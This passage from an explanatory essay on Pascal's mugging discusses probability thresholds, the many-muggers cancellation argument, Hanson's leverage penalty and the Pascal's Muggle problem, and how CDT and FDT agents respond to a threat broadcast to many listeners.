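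Ignoring every probability below some threshold works less well. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging points out that a 1 in 100 risk of disaster per century is also a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute, so whether you ignore it could depend on how you describe it. This policy can also lose you a fortune. In an example from *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, someone who treats anything up to 1 in 20 as impossible thinks he can't lose a bet that pays him a penny if a 20-sided die lands on 1 to 19 and costs him an enormous sum if it lands on 20.

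### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, look for a solution within classical decision theory. Their Pascal first tries assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. He puts the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss at less than one in *x* million, so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that if he was going to promise *x* days, 2^*x* of his colleagues are silently promising the same. This cancels out the low odds Pascal gave to large promises, so each possible promise adds almost a millionth of a day to the total, and there are infinitely many of them. Pascal could choose probabilities that fall faster, but he admits his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

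A passer-by then points out that one of the colleagues might give Pascal the same bliss for refusing. The mugger has drawn attention to one remote possibility in which paying is better, but there are just as many in which refusing is better. Pascal has no reason to think that either set is worth more, so they cancel out and he keeps his wallet. This argument doesn't depend on FDT, since the other muggers needn't predict Pascal or respond to his policy.

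Hiller and Hasan don't ignore possibilities merely because they are improbable. Driving a car for fun has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel. Likewise, the chance that a mugger will knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but stepping away from him reduces all of those chances, so Pascal should step away.

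Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of cancellation because it would have to be almost perfect. The stranger's promise to reward payment must be at least slight evidence one way or the other. If the chance of a reward for refusing is one part in a million lower than the chance of a reward for paying, the stranger can make up for the cancellation by multiplying his promise by a million. Pascal may not know which reward is more likely, but that doesn't give him a reason to think they are exactly equally likely.

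### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for lowering the probability as the promise grows. If *N* people exist, only a few can each be solely responsible for what happens to all the rest. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore put your chance of being one of them at roughly 1 in *N*. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty". If the stranger promises to save ten times as many people, the chance that you are able to save them falls to a tenth, so he gains nothing by raising his offer.

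The leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. *N* lives multiplied by a 1 in *N* chance is one expected life, which is worth far more than $5. An agent would also have to add one expected life for every number the stranger might name, and that sum has no limit. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. If describing the stranger's powers takes 100 bits, his promise is worth far less than a cent.

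A very large penalty creates the opposite problem. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a woman who assigns the mugger's claim a probability of 1/10^(10^100) can't be persuaded by the gap in the sky, because she would need about 10^100 bits of evidence, more than her brain can take in. She later rejects a colleague's simple equations for dark energy, which fit all the observations, because they imply that people alive today could affect 10^(10^100) descendants.

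She might still respond sensibly to seeing the sky open. If that sight is a billion times more likely when the stranger is telling the truth, her estimate of the probability that he is rises to a billion in *N*, and she can expect to save a billion lives by paying. She would hand over $5 while remaining practically certain that he was lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspicious, and says that if he saw the sky open, he would question whether the original probability was right.

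According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the penalty would also make us too pessimistic about ordinary problems such as global warming, where people today might affect trillions of others. This objection is less serious, because about 40 bits of evidence can overcome odds of a trillion to one, and we get far more than that by looking around. A better objection is that the penalty may not apply to a stranger who promises one person a moment of immense pleasure, because it counts people who could have been in your position. Hanson's reasoning also extends to physical events, so it would cover Bostrom's offer of a very long life, but it would not cover an intense moment that needs no extra machinery.

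The penalty concerns what to believe, so agents can use it whatever decision theory they follow. The banana argument can protect an FDT agent with unlimited utility only if she also uses something like this penalty.

### One message to many agents

A mugger of this kind doesn't have to meet his victims, because he doesn't use a weapon. He could broadcast one threat by radio to anyone listening. This takes the same effort however many people hear it, so he can profit from people who wouldn't be worth visiting individually.

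Suppose the transmission costs the mugger $1 million and reaches a million linked agents, each of whom would pay $5. He would make a profit of $4 million. A CDT agent among them reasons that her own $5 won't determine whether he transmits. An FDT agent imagines all million refusing, which would leave him with a $1 million loss, so she can treat a policy of refusing as preventing the whole broadcast. If she cares about the others' money, she also compares a single promise with the group's total loss of $5 million. A promise worth $100,000 was enough to persuade the payer who met 1,000 strangers, but it is not enough in this case.

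But the sender can still name a larger number, and he can demand more than $5. He could demand that everyone who hears him work for him from then on. If two agents who give in to such threats met, each would have a reason to threaten the other first, or to name the larger number if they spoke at the same time. An agent with badly chosen probabilities can lose everything she owns to a stranger, and if a million linked agents share those probabilities, they can all lose everything because of a single message.
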